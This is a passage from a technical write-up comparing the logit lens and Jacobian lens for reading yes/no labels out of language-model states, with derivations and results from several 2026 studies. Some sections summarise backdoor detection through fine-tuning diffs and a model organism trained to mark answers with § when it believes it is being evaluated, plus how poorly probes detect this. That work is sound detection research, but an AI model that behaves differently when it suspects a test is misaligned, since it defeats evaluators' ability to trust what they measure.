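Gurnee and colleagues credit Hernandez and colleagues with the earlier use of Jacobians. Their Jacobian lens averages over ordinary text instead of examples of one relation:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position whose state changes slightly and t′ is the position where one measures the effect. The result is one d × d matrix per layer, where d is the number of entries in the stream. The readout is

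lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Before softmax, the score of token y is

u_y · J_ℓ h_ℓ / s(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes this score the same way, but shows the learned rescaling separately. The divisor is the same for all tokens, so the ranking depends only on the inner product of h_ℓ with the vector u_y J_ℓ. The lens applies normalization after the matrix, and the derivatives do not pass through the normalization, so the lens avoids the zero-gradient problem. Like the local readout, it drops the constant term. Rohweder and colleagues point out that β is then unnecessary, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

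*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, illustrates how the matrix can change the readout, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and a 34-layer Gemma model from Google. The logit lens first gave completions such as "been" and "a", and "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, followed by words for body parts. This is a single prompt chosen as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often the lens succeeds.

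### Why the lens averages

Gurnee and colleagues average to remove what is specific to a single prompt. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that this part may be large. In their four models, the output was sensitive mainly to a median of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. The same direction could promote a concept in one prompt and suppress it in another.

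This supports averaging if the aim is a fixed dictionary that translates directions into words. But averaging may remove information about what pushes the model towards "Yes" on one particular question, so the local gradient is preferable for studying that. The local gradient is not just a noisy version of the lens, because the two methods measure different things.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a LessWrong post written at Anthropic's request, offers a plausible hypothesis for why averaging could reveal stable concepts. The hypothesis is that many parts of a model have to read and write the same concept, so they need a shared direction for it. On one prompt, the gradient may point partly in that direction and partly in others that happen to matter for that prompt. Over many prompts, the shared part adds up and the rest tends to cancel.

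A few positions or prompts can have far larger Jacobians than the rest and distort the average. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the mean with the median and tried excluding outliers. In Sonnet 4.5 the choice made little difference, and the plain mean recovered intermediate concepts slightly better. Later variants, including the J++ lens and the R-lens, alter the method to correct its faults. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compares these two with the original.

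### What future positions add

A transformer may compute information well before using it. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", models retrieve facts about Jordan while processing his name. These facts include "basketball", although it is an unlikely next word at that point. A derivative that measures only the effect on the next token could therefore give "basketball" a low score there. Including later positions raises the score if later predictions use what the model stored at "Jordan".

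The lens measures how a change at position t would alter the model's predictions at each later position of the same fixed text, without having the model generate a different continuation. The change can affect later positions only through attention, because residual connections stay within a single position.

For this reason, the identity matrix comes only from the pairs where t′ = t. According to *REVEAL* (2026), the official code adds up the effects on all later positions and then averages over t. In that form,

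J_ℓ = I + (average effect of later updates at the same position) + (average total effect on later positions)

For texts of equal length, averaging over all pairs of positions gives the same matrix divided by a constant, which the final normalization removes. Averaging over t′ separately for each t would give more weight to pairs near the end of the text and produce a different lens.

A 128-token text has 128 pairs with t′ = t and 8,128 with t′ later than t, but the size of the effect varies greatly between pairs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these lay at or close to t′ = t, especially in later layers. The others involved a few positions that influence much of the later text or receive influence from many earlier positions. In practice, the lens therefore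 reflects mostly the near future and these few positions.

It is unclear how much of the lens's advantage comes from future positions. Gurnee and colleagues tested one version restricted to t′ = t and another restricted to later positions, and they describe performance as fairly consistent across their design choices. According to the review, however, the same results show that single-position versions beat the logit lens only mildly and that future positions explain the rest of the gap. The review also reports Gurnee and colleagues' view that even the single-position version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers, which their tests may not capture well.

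Two other details can affect a replication. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the state before the last layer rather than after it, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings. They also tried fixing the attention patterns, so that a change in h_ℓ could alter the information attention moves but not how much each position attends to the others. This could increase the causal effect of the lens's directions. Implementation errors can also be easy to miss. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an individual's model card on Hugging Face, reports that saving the state before a layer instead of after it gave a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one, a difference that could be mistaken for noise.

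### One backward pass per label

The full lens needs about 4.1 million backward passes (1,000 prompts times the 4,096 rows of J_ℓ), but a yes/no question doesn't need the full matrix. It needs only u_yes J_ℓ and u_no J_ℓ, and averaging is linear:

u_y J_ℓ = u_y × (average of the Jacobians) = average of (u_y × each Jacobian)

Each product on the right takes one backward pass, which starts from the vector u_y at every position rather than from one entry of the final state. Two labels and 1,000 prompts therefore take 2,000 passes. The margin alone takes 1,000, because each pass can start from u_yes − u_no. Every pass gives results for all layers. Choosing which token should represent each label is a separate problem.

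| Readout | Backward passes in advance | Backward passes per new prompt | Numbers to store per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian lens | About 4.1 million | None | 16.8 million |
| Jacobian lens for two labels | 2,000 | None | 8,192 |
| Local gradient for two labels | None | 2 | None |

The short version saves a factor of 2,048 over the full lens and ranks the labels identically, apart from rounding. It doesn't give normalized scores, because the divisor s(J_ℓ h_ℓ) depends on every entry of J_ℓ h_ℓ. It therefore can't give the normalized margin between labels or their probabilities. Rohweder and colleagues use a technique that multiplies a prompt's Jacobian by a given vector in a constant number of passes, without building the matrix. This technique could supply the divisor, but it would have to be repeated over all 1,000 prompts for every new state.

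The local gradient needs no preparation but takes two passes for every prompt. If all texts are about equally long, the two-label lens uses less compute in total after 1,000 prompts. That point may come much sooner if ten texts are enough, as they were in Sonnet 4.5. For two labels, ten texts would mean 20 passes.

### When an average gradient equals a regression

A Jacobian describes what would happen if a state changed, while a regression describes which outputs tend to accompany which states. Under one condition the two give the same matrix. Let h be a random state with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let f(h) be the later output. The linear prediction of f(h) with the smallest average squared error has the slope

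W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

Stein's identity states that if h follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the average Jacobian of f is exactly W*. The proof is short when h is a single number with variance σ² and density p. Integration by parts turns the average derivative into

∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh

provided that f(h)p(h) goes to zero at both ends. For a Gaussian, p′(h) = −p(h)(h − μ)/σ². The right-hand side is therefore the average of f(h)(h − μ)/σ², which is the covariance of f(h) and h divided by the variance.

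The average derivative can equal the least-squares slope even when f is strongly curved. For f(h) = h² and a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, both are 2. They differ when the distribution is skewed, because the slope for h² is 2μ plus the average of (h − μ)³ divided by the variance. If the mean and variance are still 1 but a long right tail makes that average 2, the average derivative remains 2, while the rare large values make the regression line steeper, with a slope of 4.

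*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives the general formula for this gap. Write the derivative of log p(h) as its Gaussian part, −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), plus a remainder q(h). Then

W* − average Jacobian = average of [f(h) − mean of f] q(h)ᵀ

The gap is zero if the states are Gaussian or f is linear. The preprint estimated this gap in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, along with the error that remains because no linear map can exactly match a curved function. Both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which may help explain why the lens reads early layers poorly. The preprint is also by Alibaba researchers, who describe it as work in progress.

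This argument treats the later output as a function of the state at one position. In a transformer, the output also depends on the states at other positions, and these states tend to vary together. Suppose the output is h + c, where c is the state at another position, with the same variance as h and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The derivative with respect to h is 1, but a regression on h alone has a slope of 1.8, because c rises by 0.8 on average for each unit increase in h. The derivative and the slope therefore differ even though everything here is Gaussian and linear. The review gives a similar reason for preferring Jacobians, which is that a regression picks up concepts that merely tend to accompany the current one, including those that later layers have yet to compute.

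Gurnee and colleagues ran something close to a practical test when they used Stein's identity in reverse to build a "template lens" for words that span several tokens, which have no vector in the ordinary lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's states just before the word would appear, subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. They noted that the states are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than one state. On concepts that fit in one token, the template lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate concept, as expected of a method that relies on correlations.

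## Restricting either readout to a small set of labels

Perhaps ten tokens in a vocabulary of 128,256 are ways of writing "yes" or "no". Restricting a readout to a set of labels requires choosing which tokens stand for each label and how to combine their scores, and both choices can change the answer.

### From tokens to labels

The procedure is the same for the logit lens and the Jacobian lens:

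1. List the tokens that stand for each label.
2. Score each of these tokens with the lens.
3. Combine the scores within each label into one label score.
4. Subtract the label scores to get the margin, or renormalize them with softmax over the labels alone.

Choosing the tokens for each label is difficult because most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "YES", each with and without a leading space. Which form a model uses depends on the prompt. After "Answer:" a reply usually starts with a space, while at the start of a new line it usually doesn't. A readout that uses the wrong form will score the label too low. Adding synonyms such as "true" or "correct" covers more of the ways a model might answer yes, but many synonyms have other meanings. For example, a high score for "right" may come from its use as a direction.

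The simplest choice is one token per label. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) did this to find out what a language model represents at each small patch of an image. It compared the scores for "dog" and "grass", both with a leading space, and labeled each patch with the higher-scoring word. It used the logit lens and, separately, a Jacobian lens averaged over 23 images. It also compared "dog" with "cat" as a control. The control is useful because "dog" might outscore "grass" on any patch that shows an animal.

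With one token per label, the margin does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit when it computes log-probabilities, so the constant cancels in a difference:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = z_yes − z_no

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare open models with closed ones, whose providers reveal at most the log-probabilities of a few top tokens. Those values are too few to recover the constant, but the margin doesn't require it.

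### Maximum, mean or sum

If a label has several tokens, there are three common ways to combine their scores:

- Maximum: the highest score of any token in the list.
- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Sum: log Σ e^(z_t), the logarithm of the tokens' total probability, leaving out the constant that all labels share.

Suppose a lens gives these (invented) scores for the question about Lake Superior and Lake Huron:

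| Form of the word | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalized | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Capitalized, with a leading space | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Lower case | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The rules then disagree about the winner:

| Rule | Yes | No | Winner | Winner's probability over the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6.0 | 5.8 | Yes | 0.55 |
| Mean | 4.67 | 4.20 | Yes | 0.61 |
| Sum | 6.24 | 6.50 | No | 0.56 |

"Yes" has the highest single score, but "No" has two strong forms, and together they are more probable than all three forms of "Yes".

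If these scores came from the last layer, the choice between the maximum and the sum would depend on how the model generates text. The maximum suits a model that always outputs its most probable token, which would be "Yes" here as long as no token outside the lists scores higher. The sum suits a model that samples from the probabilities, because it would output some form of "No" more often than "Yes". At earlier layers the model isn't about to output anything, so there is less reason to prefer either.

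The sum also favours longer lists. If all tokens have the same score, a list of n tokens scores log n higher than a single token, which is 0.69 for a list of two. Using the same forms for every label avoids most of this bias. The mean is less sensitive to the length of the list, but a form that the model would hardly ever use can lower a label's score, as lower-case "no" does in the example.

For gradient-based readouts, the mean takes fewer backward passes than the maximum or the sum. Averaging the scores is equivalent to averaging the tokens' output rows, so each label still has a single direction and the margin still takes one backward pass per text. The maximum and the sum need a separate score for every token. With the Jacobian lens, scoring the six tokens above separately would take 6,000 backward passes for 1,000 texts, compared with 2,000 for two tokens.

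A local gradient readout avoids this cost because it can backpropagate directly from the combined score. For the sum, the chain rule gives

gradient of the label score = Σ w_t g_t, where w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_t)

Here g_t is the gradient of token t's logit, and both sums run over the label's tokens. If the scores in the example were final logits, the three forms of "Yes" would have weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (rounded), so the gradient would mostly reflect what pushes the model towards capitalized "Yes", the form it is most likely to output.

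### What renormalizing hides

Softmax over the labels alone always produces a confident-looking set of numbers, even if the model is nowhere near giving an answer. Let M be the total probability of all the labels in the full vocabulary, and let q be a label's renormalized probability. Then

full-vocabulary probability of the label = M × q

Suppose the logit lens gives "Yes" a probability of 0.00004 and "No" 0.00001 at some middle layer. "Yes" gets a renormalized probability of 0.8, exactly as it would if the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. But M, the total probability of the two labels, is only 0.00005. If all 128,256 tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.000008. "Yes" is only about five times as likely as that, and thousands of other tokens may be more likely. Reporting M next to the margin would distinguish the two cases with almost no extra work.

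The margin may still be informative when M is small, because the state may already lean towards one answer while mostly encoding something else, such as the wording of the question. But the margin then needs another check, such as whether it predicts the final answer on many prompts. M is harder to interpret for the Jacobian lens, because that lens does not predict the next token.

In the preprint *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) computed confidence both with and without restricting the readout to the answer labels. They asked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. Each prompt gave the article, then offered "real" and "fake" as options A and B, so that the answer was a single letter. Because models tend to favour "A", they assigned the letters at random for each article. They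 used the logit lens to get a prediction after every layer. Their main measure took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and its probability. The alternative compared only A and B and renormalized their probabilities.

In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word, so accuracy under the main measure was near zero until about layer 22 of 32. This means that neither letter had reached the top, not that the model preferred the wrong one. A forced choice between two randomly assigned letters would be right about half the time even if the state contained no information. A chart of the renormalized scores for the same layers would therefore have started near 50 per cent and given a quite different impression of when the answer emerged.

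The two measures agreed fairly well at the final layer. Singh and colleagues compared them by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, the error was 0.016 with the full vocabulary and 0.021 with the two letters. Across models and datasets, the larger effects differed by no more than about 0.05, though some small ones changed sign. Agreement is expected at the last layer because the model is about to output a letter, so the letters likely hold most of the probability. Singh and colleagues do not report the comparison for the middle layers, where it would matter most.

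The study's main finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The attacks put fake stories in the style of CNN or The New York Times and real ones in the style of The Sun or the National Enquirer. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 per cent of its original value, but confidence stayed high. Under the most damaging attack, every model did worse than chance on every dataset. Llama-3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 87 to 37 per cent on one dataset. In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites did far more damage than neutral ones. But GPT-3.5 wrote all the articles in that comparison, and Singh and colleagues did not test whether the same rewrites would also hurt the models on an unrelated task.

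### Tokens that score high on any prompt

A lens gives some tokens high scores almost regardless of the input. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found this while looking for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights and used lenses to translate them into words. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens improved the typical rank of the target words in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved their ranking over all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. These directions came from weights rather than from states on particular prompts, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary readings.

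An obvious correction is to subtract each token's average score over a set of reference prompts:

corrected score of t on prompt x = s_t(x) − average of s_t over the reference prompts

For the logit lens, s_t(x) is the token's output row times the normalized state. The corrected score is therefore

u_t · [norm(h_ℓ(x)) − average of norm(h_ℓ)]

which means that one can subtract the average state once instead of correcting every token separately. The same works for the Jacobian lens if one subtracts the average of norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

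A margin already removes part of the problem. Write each label's score as the sum of a shift c that affects both labels on this prompt, a constant bias b for that label, and a signal that depends on the question:

s_yes − s_no = (signal_yes − signal_no) + (b_yes − b_no)

The shift c and any bias that the two labels share cancel, but a bias towards one label remains. For example, suppose "Yes" averages 5.0 over the reference prompts and "No" averages 3.0. On a new question they score 5.5 and 4.2, so "Yes" leads by 1.3. Compared with their averages, "Yes" is up by 0.5 and "No" by 1.2, so the corrected margin is 0.7 in favour of "No". Without a correction, a strong bias could make a readout give the same answer to every question.

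The correction can itself bias the readout if the reference answers are unbalanced. If 80 per cent of them are "yes", for example, part of the average is real signal, and subtracting it shifts the readout too far towards "no". The reference set should therefore contain each answer equally often. At the last layer, the correction also changes what the readout measures, because the model generates its reply from the uncorrected scores.

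The correction may also leave a study's main metric unchanged. With one token per label, it shifts the margin by the same amount on every prompt. This can change which label scores highest, but it doesn't change how the prompts rank by margin, so the AUROC stays the same. The correction can change the AUROC if the detector uses the margin's absolute value, or if a label combines several tokens by maximum or sum.

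Singh and colleagues dealt with bias towards "A" by randomly assigning the letters in their prompts. Each individual reading is still biased, but the bias is spread evenly over real and fake articles. This only works if the labels are arbitrary, so it doesn't work for "yes" and "no", whose meanings can't be swapped.

### How much the choice of words matters

The effect of the word list is clearest in a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the preprint *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) asked whether interpretability methods could detect this recognition when the model doesn't mention it. Since there is normally no way to check what a model has recognized, they trained one that leaves a visible sign when it recognizes a test.

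They started from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluations and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. A system prompt then identified the model as a member of this family. The original model used § in fewer than 1 per cent of answers on every dataset. The trained model used it in nearly all answers to multiple-choice knowledge tests, and almost never when the system prompt stated that it was not being evaluated.

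The researchers used the Jacobian lens to predict, from states before the symbol appeared, whether § would follow. They fitted the lens on the original model, so it contained no trace of the symbol's new meaning. For each list of words, they took the log of the total probability that the lens assigned to the list (the sum rule above) and averaged it over layers 24 to 58 of 64. They fixed these layers in advance, using the depth range that Gurnee and colleagues had identified in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

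They tried 22 readouts at 11 positions. Some scored one list of words alone, while others subtracted the score for either a list of opposite words or a control list. The control list contained 100 unrelated words such as "recipe", "bicycle" and "guitar". Subtracting its score removes shifts that affect all words on a given prompt, but not a constant bias towards particular words. Averaging over prompts corrects that bias.

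Two of the readouts show how wide the range was. One followed Gurnee and colleagues and used just "fictional" and "simulation", with the control list for comparison. The other took 46 words connected with evaluation, such as "test", "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracted the score of 23 words connected with deployment, such as "customer", "production" and "real". The unequal lengths favour evaluation by a roughly constant amount, which hardly affects AUROC. At the last token before the model began to reason, the results were as follows:

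| Prompts | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Extended lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The lens appears to do hardly better than chance with the short list, but with the long lists it appears to work moderately well, and slightly better than the best of ten linear probes, which had a median of 0.661.

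The gap probably overstates the effect of the words alone, because the two readouts also differ in what they subtract, and Donnelly and colleagues report no test that varies the words and the subtraction separately. The score of 0.717 is the best of 22 readouts, selected on the same four sets of prompts used to compute it, so it would probably be lower on new sets. The BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so a readout could score well there by detecting the prompt's format.

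Even so, there is good reason to expect the choice of words to matter. The trained model used § mainly on prompts that looked like exam questions to the original model. It was slightly less likely to use it where the original model suspected that the user was trying to test it. "Fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged scenario, while "exam" and "benchmark" suit a multiple-choice question. The short list may have contained words for the wrong kind of evaluation.

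No list worked everywhere, and on Triggers even the extended lists did about as well as chance. Their performance also depended heavily on the position. On WildChat, their AUROC fell from 0.821 just before the reasoning to 0.678 at its first token and 0.527 a quarter of the way through. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested detects evaluation awareness reliably. A fair test of a word list would choose the words, the combination rule and the position on one set of prompts and measure the AUROC on another.

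### Labels that span several tokens

A multi-token label such as "black hole" has no row in the unembedding matrix. Reading only the first token fails if two labels share it, as "black hole" and "black coffee" do. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that adding or averaging the token vectors also fails, since "hole black" would get the same vector as "black hole". At the output, one can multiply the probability of "black" by the probability of "hole" given "black". But the second probability requires running the model again with "black" in the text, so a single intermediate state doesn't provide it.

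For a fixed set of answers, the easiest way around the problem is to rewrite the question as multiple choice, as the fake-news study did, so that the readout needs only the letters. However, a model may compute the answer well before linking it to a letter. The answer will then appear later in a readout of the letters than in a readout of the words.

"Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs", a preprint, proposes an extension of the Jacobian lens called the Concept Lens, which builds a vector for the whole phrase. It first uses the ordinary lens to find likely first tokens and lets the model complete them into candidate phrases. With a fixed label set the candidates are already known, so only the scoring stage is necessary:

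1. Insert the phrase into a standard prompt that asks the model to remember it and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris."
2. Save the model's states at chosen positions in the sentence about Paris. The phrase is the only part of the prompt that varies, so differences between these states must come from it.
3. Subtract the background state for each position and take a weighted average. This gives a vector v_C for phrase C.
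4. If v_C comes from a different layer from the one under study, find a vector at the studied layer that has nearly the same effect on the output according to the two layers' Jacobians.
5. Compare the direction of that effect with the state's own reading.

Apart from a constant factor, the score is

score of C = unit(norm(J_ℓ v_C)) · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

where unit(·) rescales a vector to length 1 and v_C is now the vector at layer ℓ. The third step corrects for background in the same spirit as subtracting average token scores, but does so on the states. The rescaling is necessary because the length of v_C has no clear meaning after the averaging and the move between layers. For the same reason, these scores are not log-odds, and softmax over them would not give meaningful probabilities.

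In one test, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* took 500 ordinary words that are single tokens and so already have a direction in the Jacobian lens. It split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", built a vector from the pieces, and checked which of the 500 known directions was closest to it. In five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the closest direction was the word's own for 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the words. Using the first piece alone, or the average of the two, gave the right direction for at most 66.8 per cent.

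A harder test used 2,400 prompts in which the model had to infer an unstated concept of several tokens, such as "black hole", to reach "event horizon". With the Jacobian lens, the full method ranked the concept in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of prompts on average, compared with 21.7 per cent for the earlier template lens. With the R-lens, a later variant of the Jacobian lens, it reached 54.5 per cent. Most failures occurred because the concept never became a candidate. Adding it by hand raised the success rate to between 80.2 and 98.8 per cent, depending on the model and lens.

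The higher figures are closer to the fixed-label case, where the correct label is always a candidate. They may still be too high, because a prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer within a chosen range. With a set of four labels, the correct one must score higher than the other three, which may be similar in meaning.

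## When the two readouts agree

With two labels, each readout's prediction depends only on the sign of its margin. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens therefore agree whenever their margins have the same sign, however much the rest of their word lists differ. Simple algebra shows when to expect this agreement, and several 2026 studies, all preprints or informal write-ups, show how often something similar happens in practice.

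### The condition for the same winner

Call the labels A and B, and let δ = u_A − u_B, with the learned rescaling of the final normalization folded into the rows of W_U. The normalization divisors don't affect the sign, so we can leave them out:

direct margin = δ · h

gradient-based margin = δ · Jh

Here h is the state and J is the lens matrix for its layer. The two margins are related by

δ · Jh = δ · h + δ · (J − I)h

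J adds the last term to the direct reading. If this term is smaller in magnitude than δ · h, it cannot reverse the sign, so both readouts pick the same label.

Take h = (2, 1), u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 1). The direct margin is 2 − 1 = +1, in favour of A. Two possible matrices give different results:

| J | Jh | Direct margin | δ · (J − I)h | Gradient-based margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | (2, 3) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
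| [[1, 0], [0.1, 1]] | (2, 1.2) | +1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Both matrices copy some or all of the first number into the second, where it counts in favour of B. Copying all of it puts B ahead, while copying a tenth leaves A ahead.

The condition guarantees agreement, but the readouts can also agree without it. If J is three times the identity matrix, for instance, the extra term is twice as large as the direct margin, yet the readouts agree on every state. The overall size of J is in any case partly arbitrary. As *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out, one can rescale a model's residual stream at any layer without changing the function the model computes, and J then changes by a constant factor. It is therefore better to compare J with a multiple of the identity. The readouts agree if there is any positive number c for which

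|δ · (J − cI)h| < c |δ · h|

This version is exact, except for ties. If the two margins have the same sign, setting c to their ratio makes the left-hand side zero.

The direct margin appears on the right, so small margins are the easiest to reverse. With h = (1.05, 1), the direct margin is only +0.05, and even the milder matrix changes it to −0.055. Two readouts that agree on most questions may still disagree on many of those where the direct margin is small.

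Each readout compares the state h with one fixed direction, either δ or Jᵀδ, since δ · Jh = (Jᵀδ) · h. If states pointed equally often in every direction, the share on which the readouts disagree would be the angle between δ and Jᵀδ divided by 180 degrees. That angle is 45 degrees for the stronger matrix and about 3 degrees for the milder one, so the readouts would disagree on 25 per cent and just under 2 per cent of states, respectively. Real states cluster in some directions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

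### Why agreement grows towards the output

The milder matrix resembles J at a late layer, and the stronger one resembles J at an earlier layer of the same model. Suppose each remaining layer adds a tenth of the first number to the second. One layer before the end, J is the milder matrix. Ten layers before the end, J is the product of ten such matrices, which equals the stronger one. For the same state h = (2, 1), the gradient-based margin n layers before the end is 1 − 0.2n. The readouts therefore agree over the last four layers and disagree more than five layers from the end. Real layers don't all change the state in the same direction, but near the output few layers remain to change it.

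The two lenses agree at the last layer because J is the identity or a positive multiple of it. *JLence*, an individual's reproduction of the Jacobian lens on open models, confirmed this in code. The last layer's J had 2/(S + 1) in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, where S is the length of the text. This value is the fraction of position pairs that link a position to itself.

The lens also averages over effects on later positions, and these fade near the output too. In *J-space, open models*, Elie measured how a small change at one position affected the output there and at the next position in six open models. The effect on the next position was at most a quarter as large, and only 3 to 6 per cent as large in the deepest layers. An AI model ran most of these experiments with little supervision, so the figures need an independent check. They do fit the structure of a transformer, since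 a change in a late layer has few attention layers left through which to reach other positions.

The same condition applies to a local gradient readout if one uses the prompt's own Jacobian for J and differentiates the final state before normalization. Differentiating the final logits instead gives a different margin, apart from a positive factor:

δ · Jh − m (n · Jh)/d

Here n is the normalized final state, m = δ · n is the model's final margin, and d is the number of entries in the stream. Near the output the two terms cancel, which is the zero-gradient problem again. This version can therefore contradict both lenses in the layers where they agree. The second term also varies from prompt to prompt, so, as *REVEAL* notes, averaging the derivatives of the logits is not the same as averaging the Jacobians of the residual stream.

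### Agreement by depth

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on ordinary text that they had not used to fit them. They measured how often both lenses ranked the same token first, how far apart their probability distributions were (using KL divergence in both directions), and how closely their vectors for the same token lined up (using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones).

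In the first third of the model, the two lenses almost never had the same top token, and their vectors were nearly perpendicular. Between about 38 and 58 per cent of the model's depth, the average cosine similarity rose from near zero to around 0.7, but the top tokens rarely matched. From about 62 per cent onwards, the distributions moved steadily closer and the top tokens began to match. In the last few layers, all three measures approached perfect agreement.

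Agreeing on the top token in a whole vocabulary is a much stricter test than agreeing on which of two labels ranks higher. By the geometric rule above, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees and a disagreement rate of about 25 per cent on a two-way choice. The two readouts may therefore start to agree on labels well before they agree on the top token. This is only a conjecture, because the measured cosines are for single tokens, and any component shared by all the vectors would raise those cosines but drop out of δ.

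In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the Jacobian lens ranked intermediate concepts higher than the logit lens did on all six sets of prompts. The difference was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for the other four sets, which included translation, arithmetic with several operations, and misspelled words.

*JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7 per cent of the time and the logit lens 2.7 per cent. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the logit lens did as well or better in the middle layers, which is consistent with the failed replication on GPT-2. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens matched more often through the middle layers, the logit lens overtook it later, and both reached 100 per cent at the last layer. Neither lens predicts the output well in the middle layers of any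 of these models, so a lead there is weak evidence about which lens to trust.

### Dog or grass

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* gives the clearest comparison between fixed labels, in this case "dog" and "grass". Its language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters and cannot process images on its own. A small trained adapter turns each patch of a picture of a dog on grass into a vector that the model processes like a word.

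On the patches showing the dog, the two lenses disagreed through the early layers. With the logit lens, the top label was "grass" for every patch at first, and "dog" began to replace it on the dog patches only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, the top label for the dog patches was "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while it was still "grass" for 70 to 90 per cent of the grass patches.

The choice of lens would have changed the study's conclusion. The logit lens suggests that the language model gradually identifies what the patch shows, while the Jacobian lens suggests that the adapter's output already contains the concept in nearly complete form and later layers mainly convert it into the format of the output words. A linear probe supported the Jacobian lens. Trained on the adapter's output, it separated object from background with an AUROC of 0.96, and no later layer improved on that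 by more than 0.03. The logit lens failed here because the image states started in a different format from the text states. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.02 at the input and 0.91 by layer 77.

This is an extreme case because image vectors start out so far from text vectors. It also doesn't quite test the standard lens, since the study describes differentiating each word's final logit. Even so, it shows that the two readouts can disagree on most of one class while both still produce plausible labels.

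### The old club or the new one

Text questions can produce much closer agreement. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied why models with web search still give outdated answers. Some of their prompts asked for the current club of an athlete who had changed clubs after the models' training data ended. Each of these prompts included a fact sheet naming the old club. A second version added the athlete's current Wikipedia page, which named the new club.

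They applied both lenses at the point where the model begins its answer. They scored each club by the highest logit among the first tokens of the distinctive words in its name. At the second-to-last layer, the logit lens matched the model's answer in 85.1 per cent of episodes and the Jacobian lens in 85.6 per cent. The episodes in the analysis add up to 181, so these rates would correspond to 154 and 155 episodes.

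Neither figure measures how often the lenses agree with each other. If each readout always picks one of the two clubs, two readouts with these rates could agree in anywhere from 70.7 to 99.5 per cent of episodes. Agreement is lowest if they never err on the same episode, and highest if their errors nearly always coincide. Part of the missing 15 per cent may also be unrelated to the lenses. In a third to a half of the replies, the token lists omitted the token the model actually wrote, which was often a formatting mark or a general word such as "FC".

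The study's other results show more directly how alike the readouts were. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the Wikipedia page changed the scores at layer 35 of Qwen3-8B as follows:

| Change in score | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona (new club) | +15.59 | +30.37 |
| Newcastle United (old club) | −5.96 | −11.50 |
| Barcelona's gain on Newcastle | 21.55 | 41.87 |

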